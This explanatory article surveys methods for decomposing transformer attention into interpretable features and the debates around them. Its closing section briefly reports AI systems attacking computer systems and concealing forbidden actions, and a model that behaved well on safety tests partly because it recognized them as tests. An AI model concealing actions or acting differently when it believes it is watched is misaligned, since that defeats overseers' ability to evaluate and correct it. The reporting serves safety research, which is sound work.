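Anthropic tried several ways of breaking attention layers into simpler units before it built HeadVis. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described these attempts in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025) and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting.

The easiest method is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of an attention layer, leaving the heads as they are. Researchers can calculate how much each head contributed to a feature on a given prompt, but the contributions can vary between prompts. Jermyn and colleagues found features for induction and for succession (Monday to Tuesday), and most of the features were interpretable. When they added these features to attribution graphs, the graphs showed the layer and position at which attention had moved information. This was less useful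 than they had hoped, because the new features were often easy to guess from the original graph.

An output autoencoder doesn't show what a feature looked like at the position it came from. Multi-token transcoders do. They process a whole passage in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each position $j$ and computes a sparse activation $a_m(j)$ for each feature $m$.
2. Each feature moves according to its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.
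3. A decoder writes the result along one direction, $d_m$, at the destination.

If $\lambda_{mh}$ is how much feature $m$ relies on head $h$, the mixed pattern and the output are

$$P^{(m)}_{ij} = \sum_h \lambda_{mh} A^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_m \Big(\sum_{j \le i} P^{(m)}_{ij}\, a_m(j)\Big)\, d_m$$

If two heads attend from $i$ to $j$ with weights of 0.8 and 0.1, and the feature relies on them with strengths of 0.5 and 2, the mixed weight is 0.5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. If the feature's activation at $j$ is 3, it contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 at $i$. The strengths can be negative. Jermyn and his co-authors often saw features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and they wonder whether these detect changes between neighboring tokens, as an edge detector does in an image.

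The researchers trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s or the first break in a repeating pattern in code. Induction features relied mainly on heads the researchers already knew to be induction heads.

Both methods take the attention patterns as given, so neither can explain why a head attended where it did.

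### Methods that learn new patterns

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns its own attention patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace a layer's heads with a much larger number of new ones and train them to produce the same output from the same input. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 new heads replace the 12 in each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace 32. Each new head reads a single number from each earlier position, averages these numbers with its attention weights and writes the result along one direction:

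$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_o$$

At each token only the heads with the largest $z$ count, 64 of them in Pythia and 128 in Llama. The rest contribute nothing.

He and his co-authors wanted to restrict the queries and keys to one dimension too. But performance dropped noticeably when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, which fits the suspicion that attention compares many properties at once. So they kept the full number of dimensions and saved parameters by making each group of 64 new heads in Pythia (128 in Llama) share the same queries and keys. Heads in a group therefore attend to the same places and differ only in what they move. Even with this sharing, a Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces.

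The new heads include familiar types, such as induction, successor and copy-suppression heads. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three new heads carry information about the first number to the end of the expression. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and one to last digits of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In an automated test of how well short descriptions predict activity in Pythia, Lorsa heads scored higher than output autoencoders in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and the same in 15.

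Jermyn and colleagues had tried something more ambitious, which they call an attention replacement layer. It also has many new heads, but each can have whatever rank it needs, and training penalizes complexity. Their penalty for a head is

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_*\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it tends to grow with rank. The range of $\beta$ is chosen to separate unrelated behaviors without breaking up a general one. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and let every singular value be 1:

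- Two unrelated behaviors, each of rank one, cost 1 + 1 = 2 in separate heads. In a single head both norms are 2, so the cost is $4^{0.75} \approx 2.83$. Training should favor separate heads.
- An induction behavior that can combine either of two matches with either of two contents costs 2.83 in a single head. Rank-one heads would need one for each of the four combinations, at a cost of 4. Training should favor a single head.

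This is what researchers want from attentional features, but the training worked poorly. Some new heads performed induction or completed specific phrases, but the overall results were messy. Jermyn and his colleagues mostly blame their training setup, which had many adjustable parts and no clear measure for comparing versions. They think the approach could probably work, though not easily.

They then turned to attention patterns alone, with a method they call QK diagonalization. It trains one encoder for a head's queries and another for its keys. QK attribution has to consider every pairing of a query feature with a key feature, but here the $m$-th query feature interacts only with the $m$-th key feature:

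$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_m a_m(i)\, c_m(j)$$

The method applies the softmax to these scores and learns to match the head's real attention pattern. Rank-one features matched it poorly unless the method used many of them at once. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, however many other features the researchers added. In versions covering several heads, the other features tended to cancel out. Some induction features matched surnames, and others matched syllables in words beginning with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that rank-one features can't reproduce attention patterns, and they moved on to features of higher rank.

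| Method | What it learns | What it keeps from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | Features of the layer's output | The heads, unchanged |
| Multi-token transcoder | What each feature reads and writes, and which heads move it | Attention patterns |
| Lorsa | Thousands of heads with one output direction each | Nothing inside the layer |
| Attention replacement layer | Many heads, each with its own rank | Nothing inside the layer |
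| QK diagonalization | Matched pairs of query and key features | What the heads copy and write |

### One behavior, many features

The first three methods in the table give each feature a single output direction. This helps with polysemantic heads, because behaviors with different output directions end up in different features. It also helps when several heads share a behavior, because their outputs add up to one direction.

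But it breaks up any behavior that requires many different outputs. A literal induction head can copy "red" in one passage and "door" in another. If these outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), no feature that always writes along the same line can produce both. The replacement needs at least two features, and in practice a great many, since the head can copy almost any token. He et al. list separate Lorsa heads for induction on last names, on abbreviations, in Italian, after "and" or "with", and on the word fragment "ve". A reader of this list would learn much about what the model copies, but might not notice that one rule covers all of it.

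One possible fix is to group the features afterward. In the multi-token transcoders, induction features often relied on nearly the same mixture of heads, so they formed clusters. The cluster sizes followed a smooth curve with no natural gap, although Jermyn and colleagues had expected many small clusters for simple behaviors and a few large ones for copying. Some behaviors seem to move one kind of information, some move almost everything, and many fall in between. The clusters therefore don't show where one attentional feature should end and another begin.

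### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to take apart the model's weights instead of training a substitute for the layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which came out in April 2026 from a team led by the company Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

An attention layer can be split into pieces in many ways. The method looks for a split in which only a few pieces matter on any given text and the rest can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Random removals might miss a harmful combination, so during training the method searches for the most damaging removals and adjusts the pieces until even those have little effect.

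The team applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One piece of a query matrix responds to certain forms of "to be" and, together with one piece of the key matrix, detects "it" followed by such a verb. A piece usually affects several heads, so the method doesn't rely on the head being the right unit. The team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

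Because the pieces are parts of the real weights, they are less likely to describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. But the rank problem remains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that each piece lies within one matrix, so a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers appears only after someone groups the pieces. The Goodfire team has a method for grouping them but rarely used it, because most pieces could be understood on their own. Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of a model as large as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

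Researchers can also change the model itself to make its attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives GPT-2 additional training that discourages it from attending to more positions than it needs. Explaining 90 percent of an output then takes 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs on average. In one example, it took five heads, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. This approach could suit a company that trains its own models, but an explanation of the retrained model may not apply to the original.

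### Do heads share features?

Jermyn and his co-authors reported significant evidence of attention superposition, in which models spread attentional features over several heads. A year later, in May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had "no confirmed example" in a real language model. The two papers share several authors, including Jermyn and Luger.

The 2025 evidence comes mainly from comparing two kinds of multi-token transcoder, one in which each feature could use any mixture of heads and one in which each feature could use only a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

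In a second experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors from layer 4, another on those from layer 10, and a third on both together. For the same error, the third needed about half as many active features as the first two combined. They take this as evidence that some features span layers as well as heads.

He et al. found something similar using a different method. About 25 percent of their learned heads corresponded to more than one head of the original model. One of these learned heads handles induction for the word "you", and two original heads in the same layer of Pythia-160M contribute to it almost equally.

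Both of those original heads also perform induction when examined separately, so this case isn't what Luger and colleagues are looking for. They want a behavior that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The character-counting heads don't qualify either, because each one is interpretable by itself even though the count depends on all of them.

Much of the 2025 result could arise simply because different heads carry the same information. Suppose two induction heads both carry "red" to the same position. A transcoder that can mix heads needs one active feature for this, while one that can't needs two, even though a researcher could understand either head alone. The gain from combining layers 4 and 10 may have a similar explanation. Jermyn and his co-authors chose those layers because they had the clearest induction heads, and two layers that read the same information will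 share features.

So the two statements are compatible. Averages over thousands of features give good evidence that heads share work. There is much less evidence that they contain features that nobody could find by studying heads one at a time. The unrelated-looking connections in the single-head transcoders may be a sign of such features, but Jermyn and colleagues do not trace any of these connections to a specific hidden behavior.

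Luger and colleagues also suggest looking for a feature that exists only in the weak activity of many heads, each of which looks simple when strongly active. Earlier researchers found a feature for Hebrew text hidden this way among neurons. HeadVis would be a poor tool for finding the equivalent in attention, because it ranks passages by their strongest connection. Toy models can't settle whether real heads contain such features. One from Anthropic puts five attentional features into two heads, but it isn't clear that real heads work the same way.

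### Are neurons the wrong comparison?

The case for attentional features assumes that transcoders were the right response to messy neurons. In late 2026, several researchers challenged that assumption.

Cammarata, of Goodfire, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. These figures are a working hypothesis based on preliminary checks, and they depend on what counts as one job. He thinks many odd combinations arise because a neuron starts with one pattern and expands into related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

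*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested this picture in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the studied neuron activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what neurons do. In a fairly easy test, another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description alone repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The study still found some neurons that are truly polysemantic.

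Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows program, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons output. One neuron in Llama 3.1-8B is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. The link is the neuron's output, which promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

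*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies by measuring how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, the figure from the Goodfire study. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times higher in the largest because it has many more neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining a single prediction can still involve a very large number of them.

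None of these studies examined attention heads, and their main result probably doesn't carry over. "Promotes John" can describe almost everything a neuron writes, but a head can write "John" in one passage and a line break in the next. Direct evidence also suggests that the result doesn't apply to heads. The survey of GPT-2 Small found several roles in at least 90 percent of them, and it is hard to see how years and line widths could come from one idea.

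The neuron studies suggest that researchers can be too quick to call a unit polysemantic. Copy suppression explained seemingly unrelated behaviors of a GPT-2 head, much as "John" did for the Llama neuron, and the answer selection head may be another such case. Some heads in the GPT-2 survey might also look simpler if researchers examined what they write as well as where they attend. If so, fewer heads would need splitting, but the rest would still need a method that can handle high rank.

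### Anthropic and Google DeepMind change priorities

Anthropic now puts less of its effort into this problem. Lindsey said on December 3, 2026 that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it shifted toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is a less reliable way to catch bad intentions. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has reported a similar decline between two of its models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it did so. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put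 into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose a practical problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it and try the simplest methods first. Its leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in a set of safety tests, but partly because it recognized that they were tests. When researchers subtracted the direction that represented this recognition, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. This method used a single direction without decomposing the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

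The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reproduced activations with a given number of features. Nanda and his co-authors came to think they learned little from this measure, because nobody could say how much a smaller error would improve understanding. The same criticism applies to much of the research on attention. The comparison of single-head and ordinary transcoders, for instance, also uses reconstruction accuracy and the number of features.

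They agree that some of the field should pursue ambitious basic science, which may produce the most important discoveries, but they argue that too many researchers already prefer it. Members of their own team disagree about how much of it to do. One reply to the post objects that nobody can plan a major discovery around its uses, since Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would change before he had the theory. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects instead that if interpretability methods must always compete on practical tasks with methods that take fewer resources, researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

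Basic research on attention has practical value. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose wrong answers to questions that mentioned harmful intentions, researchers could explain the errors only because they had a way to break attention scores into parts. An investigation of more serious misbehavior could run into a similar problem, and methods that treat attention patterns as given would not help.

Luger and colleagues also suggest some small next steps, such as trying the existing methods on a few early-layer heads that are already easy to read in HeadVis, where mistakes would be obvious. Nanda and colleagues recommend checking after about two weeks whether a line of research is producing anything, and accept a correct, testable prediction as evidence of progress. Splitting the line width head, as Luger and colleagues propose, could meet that standard, because the new head for years should stop responding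 at 1987, as the original does.
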